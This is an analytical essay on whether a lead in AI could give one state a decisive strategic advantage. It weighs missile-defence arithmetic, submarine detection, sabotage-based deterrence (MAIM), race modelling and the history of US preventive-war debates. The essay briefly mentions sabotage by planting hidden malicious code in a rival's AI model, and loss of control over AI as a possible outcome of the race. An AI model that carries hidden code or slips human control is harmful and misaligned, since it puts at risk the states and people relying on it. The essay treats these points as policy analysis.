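Suppose M missiles survive the first strike. The leader fires n interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a chance p of hitting. A missile gets through only if all n miss, which has probability

q = (1 − p)ⁿ

On average, Mq missiles get through. The chance that none does is (1 − q)^M.

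If 20 missiles survive and the United States fires two interceptors at each, it uses 40 of its 44. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying its target, each missile has about a 20% chance of getting through. About four would get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is about 1%.

| Interceptors per missile | Total for 20 missiles | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
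|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | Below 0.001% |
| 2 | 40 | 4.1 | 1% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 6 | 120 | 0.17 | 85% |
| 8 | 160 | 0.03 | 97% |

In 2017 President Trump said that American interceptors were 97% effective. That is close to the 96% chance that four interceptors, each 55% effective, would stop a single missile. If four were fired at each of 20 missiles, the chance of stopping all 20 would be less than half. Raising that chance to 95% would take eight interceptors per missile.

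These figures assume, in the leader's favour, that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, and that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each missile released four warheads before the interceptors reached it, the leader would face 80 targets and need 800 interceptors, ten for each target. If each missile instead carried one warhead and three decoys that the leader could not distinguish from it, firing eight interceptors at each of the 80 objects would take 640.

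Whether the interceptors fail independently may matter most. If there is a 5% chance that a single fault, such as a software error, disables the whole system, the chance of stopping every missile stays below 95%, however many interceptors the leader buys.

If interceptors improved to 90% reliability, three per missile would be enough, or 60 in total. AI might well bring such an improvement, because the part of the American interceptor that strikes the warhead is a 1990s design and its performance depends heavily on software.

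*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building missiles has a large advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage passes to the side building interceptors.

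But this example allows only one interceptor per missile. With eight, the leader spends $800,000 to neutralise a $1 million missile, and a few cheap decoys would again make defence cost more than attack. Interceptors in orbit are much less cost-effective. At the prices in Pimpale's longer study, each extra missile that the rival can fire from the same place requires another 10,000 interceptors, which cost about $2 billion, far more than any plausible missile. AI may make the orbital layer affordable against a small number of surviving missiles, but it does not make it cheaper than the missiles it has to stop.

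### Can the weapons stay hidden?

The shield has fewer missiles to stop if the first strike destroys more of the rival's nuclear weapons. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that these weapons are becoming easier to destroy. Their 2006 article "The End of MAD?" described how an American surprise attack could destroy Russia's nuclear forces while they were on low alert. Russia was still recovering from the Soviet collapse at the time, and Pimpale thinks that several of the article's assumptions were optimistic.

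States protect some weapons by hardening them, as with concrete silos, and others by hiding them. In 2017, Lieber and Press made the more general argument that more accurate missiles are defeating the hardening and better sensors are defeating the concealment. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes how the two renewed their warning 17 years after the first article, with more emphasis on conventional wars that lead to nuclear threats.

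A country's ability to retaliate can be weaker than most people suppose. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Some scholars believe that China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010. Such weakness tends not to last. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines, and the Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

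Submarines matter most because they are the hardest weapons to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years beyond what the navy would otherwise have expected by the time that submarine retired.

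This is a thought experiment, and the paper makes no forecasts. It assumes faster progress only in detection, though AI could also help engineers make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing. Detection would still have a slight advantage, because a navy keeps a submarine for about 40 years and can replace sensors much more often.

Winter-Levy thinks the physics of finding submarines will remain very difficult. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it and is getting noisier. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years.

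AI could also make the search harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping a military deceive its enemy more than it helps the enemy see. If both sides have similar AI, the hiders will probably keep up. Nobody outside government can say much about what would happen if one side had a large lead, partly because navies keep their current detection abilities secret.

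### Is a 95% effective strike enough?

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) sums up their argument with the example of a strike that is 95% effective (Winter-Levy's own example is 90%). Most leaders would still not risk it, because the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do unacceptable damage to the United States. Such a strike would leave China with 30 of 600 warheads, or 50 if it has 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon forecasts.

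An average also hides how weapons survive. The leader either finds a submarine or misses it, and Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If the leader has a 95% chance of finding each of five submarines, independently of the others, its chance of finding all five is only 77%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, it needs a 99% chance of finding each one.

The leader would also have to trust these numbers without testing them. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe and act on an AI system's supposedly complete list of Chinese nuclear weapon locations. Even a correct list would look doubtful, because producing it would require identifying every decoy.

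This argument does not fully answer Pimpale, though, because he combines the strike with a shield that only has to stop the warheads that survive it. On the simple assumptions above, 240 interceptors would have a 95% chance of stopping all 30 surviving Chinese warheads. The plan then depends on whether the shield would work if those assumptions did not hold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it would, since decoys are cheaper than interceptors and missiles can come from unexpected directions. The shield seems the weakest part of Pimpale's case, and he agrees that defence against an intact arsenal is probably implausible.

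Winter-Levy also acknowledges that his view belongs to one side of an old dispute. Most academics who study deterrence think a 90% effective first strike achieves almost nothing, because the surviving 10% of weapons would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of 20. On that view, a strong but imperfect first-strike capability is worth having because it makes American threats more believable, though that alone is not a DSA.

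### What the rival can do

A rival would see much of this coming, since nobody can hide 100,000 weapons in orbit. Lamb and Grego expect other countries to respond to Golden Dome even if it never works, because those countries must plan for what it might become. Vladimir Putin announced new Russian delivery systems in 2018, presenting them as a response to America's withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences.

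A rival's simplest response is to build more weapons. If it doubles its arsenal, a strike that was 95% effective must be 97.5% effective to leave the same number of weapons. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, so Russia is free to put more warheads on the missiles it already has. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and that Washington has not engaged constructively with the other two on new limits.

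Many other countermeasures need little technology. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones faster or more often. A rival that has fallen behind in AI can therefore use these measures without catching up.

The rival could also attack the satellites. King (2026), in *Golden Dome must be ready for a nuclear attack in space*, describes a 1962 American test that detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. The explosion created a belt of radiation, and several satellites failed over the following months. Pimpale worries less about this, because a successful surprise strike would leave the rival few forces to attack anything in space. This reasoning would not apply if the rival attacked first in a crisis.

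Pimpale also considers more drastic options. The rival could try to slow the leader's AI through sabotage or by cutting off its chips, but this works only before the leader has built its new weapons. It could threaten to use indiscriminate "doomsday" weapons, which he treats as a last resort that most of the world would oppose. Or it could negotiate, though the leader would want large concessions because it expects to be stronger later, and the rival would need some assurance that the leader would keep its word. Pimpale suggests that the leader could put recent missile designs or an AI model in escrow, to be released to the rival if the leader broke the agreement. A leader that accepted this would give up part of its DSA in return for the concessions.

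He concludes that none of these options is foolproof and that all of them get worse as the gap grows. Winter-Levy is more confident in the defender, and he seems to be right about the cheap measures, at least for a rival that starts early.

A government that fears a disarming strike may take dangerous countermeasures, such as letting junior officers launch or planning to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Horowitz (2026) considers it likely that states with less confidence in their second strike will adopt AI in riskier ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A leader that nears a DSA may therefore face a higher risk of nuclear war before it has the means to survive one.

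### How much retaliation is compatible with "decisive"?

In Pimpale's study, an attacker has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disarm every other state without suffering "unacceptable damage". Winter-Levy says nobody can define unacceptable damage in advance, because it depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology.

The number of interceptors the leader must build depends heavily on how many hits its government would accept. With the same 20 surviving missiles and interceptors that each have a 55% chance of stopping one, a government that would accept no hits needs eight interceptors per missile, or 160 in total, to be 95% sure of success. If it would accept two hits, it needs only four per missile, or 80 in total, for the same confidence.

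The working definition also requires that a government be able to continue its own development after retaliation, however much damage it is willing to tolerate. A ruthless government might accept the loss of several cities, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage if a few warheads had destroyed its chip plants and halted that development.

The limit also applies to retaliation from all other actors, since the definition covers them all. If the United States disarmed China, it would still face Russia. If China struck the United States, China would have to consider Britain and France, which are committed to defending their ally, although nobody knows whether they would do so. A leader with a 90% chance of disarming each of two rivals has only an 81% chance of disarming both, if the outcomes are independent.

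A reasonable standard would be at least a 95% chance that the combined retaliation does less damage than the government would accept and less than its research and industry could survive. No country appears to be near this standard today. The United States has 44 interceptors, which could not reliably stop the missiles from a single undetected submarine.

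## Reaching the advantage before rivals react

Suppose a country's lead in AI would give it a DSA in three years if no one interfered. Rivals who see this coming have three years to act. The country does not meet the working definition during that time, because it cannot yet stop them. Whether it ever does depends on whether it can finish before rivals notice its lead, decide how to respond and act.

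### The timing condition

Count from the moment when the leader's technology is good enough for it to start building the means of stopping its rivals. Let B be the breakout time, D the time rivals need to detect what is happening, and R the time they then need to choose a response and carry it out. The leader gets its advantage if

B < D + R

or if its project can withstand the response.

Pimpale estimates B at two to five years, which makes this condition hard to meet. If a rival took six months to recognise the danger and another year to prepare and launch an attack, it would act after 18 months, six months before even the fastest breakout was complete. It would probably notice sooner, because a missile shield in orbit is hard to hide. It could also recognise the danger before the leader reaches the starting point, which would make D negative.

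A rival can also use the time to catch up. Suppose the United States leads China in AI by six months, both countries advance at the same pace, and the United States begins a two-year breakout. After six months, China has AI as good as the United States had at the start, which leaves it 18 months to design better decoys, quieter submarines or interceptors of its own. A five-year breakout would leave it four and a half years. Even the lead of up to two years that Anthropic hopes for would at best equal the shortest breakout. The American lead would therefore have to grow considerably during the breakout, or AI would have to make construction much faster.

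The leader may not need to finish everything, though. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, makes this point. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to block an attack. If so, B should run only until the leader can defeat its rivals' response, which might be well before it can disarm them.

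### Why a coming DSA invites attack

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on these incentives called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a great power will sabotage any rival's project to build AI that could dominate it. It might start by covertly hacking a training run to spoil it, then move on to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres if that fails. Such sabotage would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to head off an imminent attack. Each side knows the other would do this, which should deter both from seeking dominance.

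MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that states discuss in advance what would trigger sabotage, escalate in steps so that the other side can back down, and accept inspections. They also advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a step towards war.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar prediction but oppose the race altogether. In *The Manhattan Trap* they argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true:

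- Its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It could hide its progress. They think this unlikely, because a project of this size uses so much energy, equipment and staff.
- Its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning. That requires a very close race, in which nobody can spare time for safety.

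The last of these is probably closest to the present situation. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If this view helps to keep the peace, a policy of widening the American lead carries a risk that its supporters rarely consider, because it takes away China's reason to wait.

Secrecy creates a further problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up and the United States gets no DSA. If it can't, an attack becomes more attractive. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the players who had fallen behind regularly went to war, although players in a war game risk nothing by fighting. Amadori and colleagues expect an unrestrained race between superpowers to end in a war to stop the leader, permanent domination by the winner, or loss of control of the AI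 itself, so on their view a DSA is only one possible result.

### Would rivals notice in time?

A rival can count data centres and chips from outside, but these counts may be a poor measure of how good the AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, cites DeepSeek's efficient R1 model, which senior American officials said had surprised them. Progress may also come in spurts, and at many sites at once. Arnold adds that spying is provocative, since an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

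It is hard to judge how much a company has sped up, even with inside information. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and could give only a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have less information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their policy but not of the prediction, because a state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. They also say that in most projections, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors, would take months to years to produce superintelligence. That would give rivals time to respond.

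Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an AI takeoff that is too fast may catch China by surprise, while one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks China would probably notice a takeoff that lasted months to years. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a leader could pull away gradually, because rivals would see the result coming and have time to steal the technology or attack.

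The breakout in Pimpale's scenario can be split into two parts. Better AI might appear inside a laboratory in months, with few outward signs. The factories, rocket launches and interceptors come afterwards, take years and are easy to see. A rival that missed the first part could still respond during the second, while its nuclear missiles still worked. But by then the leader would be better defended, and bombing its data centres might no longer be enough because it would already have its designs. Arnold's worry is therefore most serious if superintelligence can produce something decisive without much construction, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

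### When would they attack?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has been launched. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line in AI should be a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, which leaves almost no margin for error. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

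A leader can also approach any such line in small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one group of research tasks between March and October 2026. No single step gave anyone an obvious reason to start a war, and it is hard to say what success rate would. Hendrycks and Khoja think an exact threshold is unnecessary. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. Ambiguity may well deter an act that unusual, but it seems less likely to deter laboratories from doing slightly more of what they already do every day.

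The same American threat could also protect American AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that China would risk nuclear war by attacking American data centres, and might prefer to risk American domination. They note that governments regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Iran weakened that norm when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States, so this shows little about what China would do in peacetime.

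Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM will keep the peace needs to explain why the 17% should be much lower.

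### Would an attack stop the project?

If a saboteur corrupts a training run, Abecassis writes, the developers can restart from the last good saved copy. They can also rebuild destroyed data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

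Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI currently depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to go underground easily. The supply chain for their chips is fragile, and protecting everything would take time and money that the leader would otherwise spend on research. Delaney adds that a rival could insert hidden malicious code into a model, or merely claim to have, and the leader might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. More drastically, a rival could explode a nuclear weapon high above the leader's country, which would wreck electronics over a wide area and might set AI back by years.

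An attack that only delays the leader can still be worth making. Suppose the leader has a year of work left, and a rival attacks every six months, stopping work for four months each time. The leader then works for only two months in every six, so the remaining year of work takes three years. If the rival's own research continues, it gains two years. It gains far less if the leader retaliates in kind. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing at a slower pace. He has not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development.

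The six-month delay in Delaney's definition would add little to a five-year breakout, but it would wipe out a six-month lead if the attacker kept working. Theft could also wipe out a lead, without destroying anything. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counted stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. To meet the timing condition, a leader would therefore have to protect its files as well as its buildings.

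### A model of the race

Whether states race depends partly on how much they expect to gain by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 0, it doesn't matter who wins, and if W = 1, the loser gets nothing, which is close to what a decisive strategic advantage means. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against one that pauses, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, in which case both states lose C.

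Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Let g = (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)]·(1 − e^(−g))·p − 1

and it does best to pause even against a rival that races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)]·(e^g − 1)·p − 1

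The table gives both thresholds for two evenly matched states, so that p is one half.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Any C | C above 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. When this ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", which in the model is true only in the middle range.

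Roussel and colleagues treat W as known, although nobody knows how large the winner's advantage would be. Their payoffs are linear in W, so a state that cares only about its average result would use its average estimate of W. If it saw a 30% chance that the winner takes everything and a 70% chance that winning brings no advantage, it would act as if W were 0.3. It would then pause if its rival did, however small C was. A state that plans for the worst case would act as if W were 1. Doubt about whether a DSA is possible therefore favours restraint among states that weigh probabilities, but may not restrain those that can't tolerate even a small chance of subjugation.

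A large lead doesn't necessarily end the race. If the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it can accept the risk of pausing. But the laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 19% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so unless C is above 3.9.

In the model, neither state can attack the other, and each chooses only once. The payoffs still suggest that a laggard would be more tempted to attack if it believed the winner would take everything, because it would have much less to lose from a war. If both race and W = 1, the laggard can expect only about 0.04, before subtracting the shared risk of catastrophe. If W = 0.3, it can expect about 0.61, because losing still leaves it fairly well off.

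### War over a DSA that isn't coming

A government has to act on its own estimate of what a rival is about to achieve. Let b be the probability it assigns to the rival gaining a DSA and using it against it. Let V be what it would lose in that case, e the chance that an attack would prevent this, and K the expected cost of attacking, including any war that follows. Attacking looks worthwhile if

b·e·V > K

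A government that wrongly believes a DSA is near has the same reason to attack as one that is right, because this condition depends on the probability a government assigns to a DSA, not the true probability. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it wrongly believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) breaks the estimate b into three beliefs: that AI can produce a DSA, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose V is 100, K is 20 and an attack has a 50% chance of working. Attacking then looks worthwhile if b is above 40%. A rival that is 80% sure of each belief, given the ones before it, puts b at 51% and attacks, while one that is 70% sure of each puts b at 34% and does not. A fairly small misjudgement repeated across all three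 beliefs can therefore determine whether the rival attacks.

Such a misjudgement can happen in several ways. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Foreign governments may also mistake a company's project for a state's. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Companies also have commercial reasons to sound confident, and foreign intelligence services hear the same announcements as investors, such as OpenAI's target date for automating its research.

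Fear of a preventive attack can cause a war. If the leader believes its rival thinks superintelligence is close and will therefore attack, the leader has a reason to strike first. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike even earlier. This can happen even if neither is near a DSA. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues gave much the same reason when they warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other intensely, with no clear sign of when the danger had arrived.

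Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. According to the newsletter Import AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will bring decisive and lasting advantages to whoever gets it first. Uncertainty could make governments cautious, as Abecassis notes, or it could lead them to assume the worst.

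A leader can try to lower b by persuading its rivals that it would not use a DSA to destroy them. In the example above, cutting only the last of the three beliefs from 80% to 50% lowers b to 32%, below the level at which the rival attacks. Patell and Guest think reassurance is feasible if rivals are already unsure about the other two. Reassuring rivals is much harder if they are sure that a DSA is coming, because a government with aggressive plans would make the same promises while it waited for the DSA. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose the next election.

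## Whether willingness to use the advantage belongs in the definition

The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union. Some American generals and officials wanted to attack before that lead ran out, but no president gave the order. On Bostrom's view, whether the lead was a DSA depends only on what American bombers could have achieved. Under the working definition, it also depends on whether an American government would plausibly have sent them.

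### Three meanings of "usable"

An advantage seems decisive only if its holder can credibly use it, but "credibly usable" can mean three things:

- The means would work if the holder's leaders ordered its use (ability).
- The leaders would give the order (will).
- Rivals believe that the leaders would give it (credibility).

A pacifist government that inherits a weapon that could completely disarm its rivals has the ability but not the will, though its rivals may not know it is unwilling. A government that bluffs with a broken weapon has only credibility. A fanatical group that would end civilisation if it could has only the will.

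Bostrom and Pimpale disagree about will. Credibility matters for threats, and whether a threat alone can make a rival stop is a separate problem.

Whether a failure to act shows a lack of ability or a lack of will depends on who the actor is. Suppose a president orders a disarming strike and the officers at the launch sites refuse. If the actor is the president, she lacked the ability, because she could not get the weapons launched, but if the actor is the United States, it lacked the will. An analyst therefore has to name the actor before asking whether it has the ability to strike or the will to do so.

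### Capacity or intention

Bostrom and Sytsma both leave intent out of their definitions, so one can ask whether a government that gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would use it. If the definition included willingness, the answer would always be "plausibly, yes", and it would be contradictory to say that the United States had a DSA in 1948 but would never have used it.

Pimpale includes willingness in the definition because many actors avoid risk, follow moral rules or face political limits. His example is a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a select few who are immune. A terrorist group might find this acceptable, but no democracy would consider it, so the weapon could be a DSA for the group but not for a democracy.

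The example is not clear-cut, because the definition also requires the group to continue its own technological development. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, who would be scattered, with the industries they depended on in ruins. Unless the group had machines that could run mines, power stations and chip plants without human workers, it would have stopped its own progress along with everyone else's. The difference in will remains, but the group might still not meet the definition.

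Pimpale's definition also requires more than his reason supports. His reason excludes only weapons that an actor would never use, even after an attack, but his definition requires the will to stop other actors from developing stronger technology, which usually means acting first. Many governments would retaliate with nuclear weapons but would never start a nuclear war to close a foreign laboratory. Their weapons are useful to them, but they lack the will that the definition requires.

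How much willingness matters also depends on whether the capability is secret. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after rivals learn of them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. A public capability may influence rivals even if its owner would never use it, because they can't be sure of that, but a covert one has no effect until somebody uses it. His argument is therefore strongest for covert capabilities and weakest for ones like the American atomic bomb, which had been public knowledge since Hiroshima.

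### What American bombs could have done

The United States kept a large superiority in numbers well after its monopoly ended. The US Department of Energy (1993) lists the size of the stockpile in each year:

| Year | American warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 |
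| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |

The Soviet Union had about five warheads in 1950 and 200 in 1955.

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to carry out its own war plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine. The planners did not know this, because they had no reliable information about the stockpile. A plan from early 1949 needed 133 bombs for 70 industrial centres. The stockpile passed that number during 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

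Even a successful attack might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of officers completed the Harmon Report, which assessed for the Joint Chiefs of Staff what atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). It did not expect the Soviet people to lose the will to fight, and thought the attack might unite them.

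The committee was studying how to win a war, which is not quite the same as stopping a bomb project. Stopping the project would have required fewer bombs than winning the war if the Americans had known where to drop them. But American intelligence on the Soviet Union was too limited for detailed targeting, and the main Soviet nuclear sites were in closed towns that did not appear on maps. A government that had lost a third of its industry and most of its large cities might have given up its bomb project or put everything it had left into it.

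The United States also could not have done this alone. Its B-29 and B-50 bombers needed bases near the Soviet Union, in places such as Britain, and only the newer B-36 could attack from American soil. Planners expected the Red Army to respond to any war by overrunning most of western Europe. In one early plan, 113 Soviet divisions faced 17 Western ones, and the Soviet Union's satellites had another 84. The allies whose bases the bombers needed would have suffered most from such an invasion.

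The last clause of the working definition was the easiest for the United States to meet. Soviet forces could barely reach North America in the 1940s, so American laboratories could have kept working throughout such a war.

By the mid-1950s the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country. The explosive power of the American stockpile had grown about 40-fold between 1953 and 1955, mainly because of hydrogen bombs. But the Soviet Union now had its own bombs, with which it could have devastated western Europe and perhaps hit some American cities. Halting the Soviet nuclear program would now have required destroying those weapons as well as the factories that made them.

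### The preventive-war debate

Some fairly senior people supported a preventive attack. In December 1947 a board led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, recommended that the United States revise its traditional idea of what counts as aggression so that the armed forces could strike before a potential enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with these paragraphs marked for his attention. They said the decision was political and his to make, but did not argue against the recommendation.

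In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and said that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. The Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that Americans went on talking about preventive war even after Truman had curbed official discussion of it.

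Supporters of preventive war often denied that it would be preventive. Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy you, so attacking that force is self-defence. General George Kenney, who had led Strategic Air Command, wrote that a war with the Soviet Union could not be preventive "because we are already at war". *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study that the Pentagon later released, argues that much of the distinction between preventive war and pre-emption is a moral preference for peace and has little analytic content. That probably goes too far, since it matters whether an enemy is about to attack. But the generals' arguments show how a government that refuses on principle to strike first could persuade itself to do so.

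Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* is named for the worry that American nuclear superiority was valuable but temporary. He found that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread inside the government. Reviewers in a roundtable for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, thought he overstated its importance. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist of the time, called preventive war a live issue before 1950, but only among "a very small but earnest minority".

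Truman rejected the idea. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman and others later described the late 1940s in the language of deterrence, although military planners had been preparing to win a war. This is a reason to doubt the memoirs as a guide to military thinking, but Truman acted consistently with them when he had the Joint Chiefs' marked paragraphs in front of him and did not adopt them.

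President Eisenhower is harder to classify. In 1953 he ordered Solarium, a review of national security policy in which his planners presented preventive war as one option. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he answered that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". During the same review he wrote himself a note: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms." Yet that September he told his Secretary of State that if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment, for the sake of future generations. At the end of 1954 his government formally rejected preventive war.

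### Will, ability or both?

In 1946 the United States clearly lacked the ability to halt the Soviet programme. From about 1949 to 1952 its ability was doubtful and its government was unwilling. By 1954 it could do far more damage, but so could the Soviet Union, and official US policy ruled out starting the war. The United States never had both a reliable means of halting the programme and a government prepared to use it, so its monopoly does not meet the working definition. The monopoly probably fails an ability-only definition too, although the early 1950s are arguable.

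The two shortages were also connected, because a president who had just read that an atomic offensive would leave most of Soviet industry standing had less reason to want one. Trachtenberg argues that American leaders avoided confrontation in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became more willing to take risks as rearmament progressed. If the Harmon committee had predicted a quick Soviet surrender with few deaths, Truman might have been more tempted to order an attack. Nobody can tell from the record how restrained he would have been with a better weapon.

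Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, says that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, so that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. "Could never" doesn't distinguish between being unable to use the advantage and being unwilling to. A government that had no chance of success is in a very different position from one that might have succeeded but thought it wrong to try, especially if a less scrupulous government might replace it.

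In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions once fighting had begun. He was willing to use the bomb if the Soviet Union attacked, but not to start a war. A leader that wants to halt its rivals by force generally has to start the war, so an analyst may learn more from its attitude to preventive war than from its attitude to nuclear weapons.

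### The nuclear taboo

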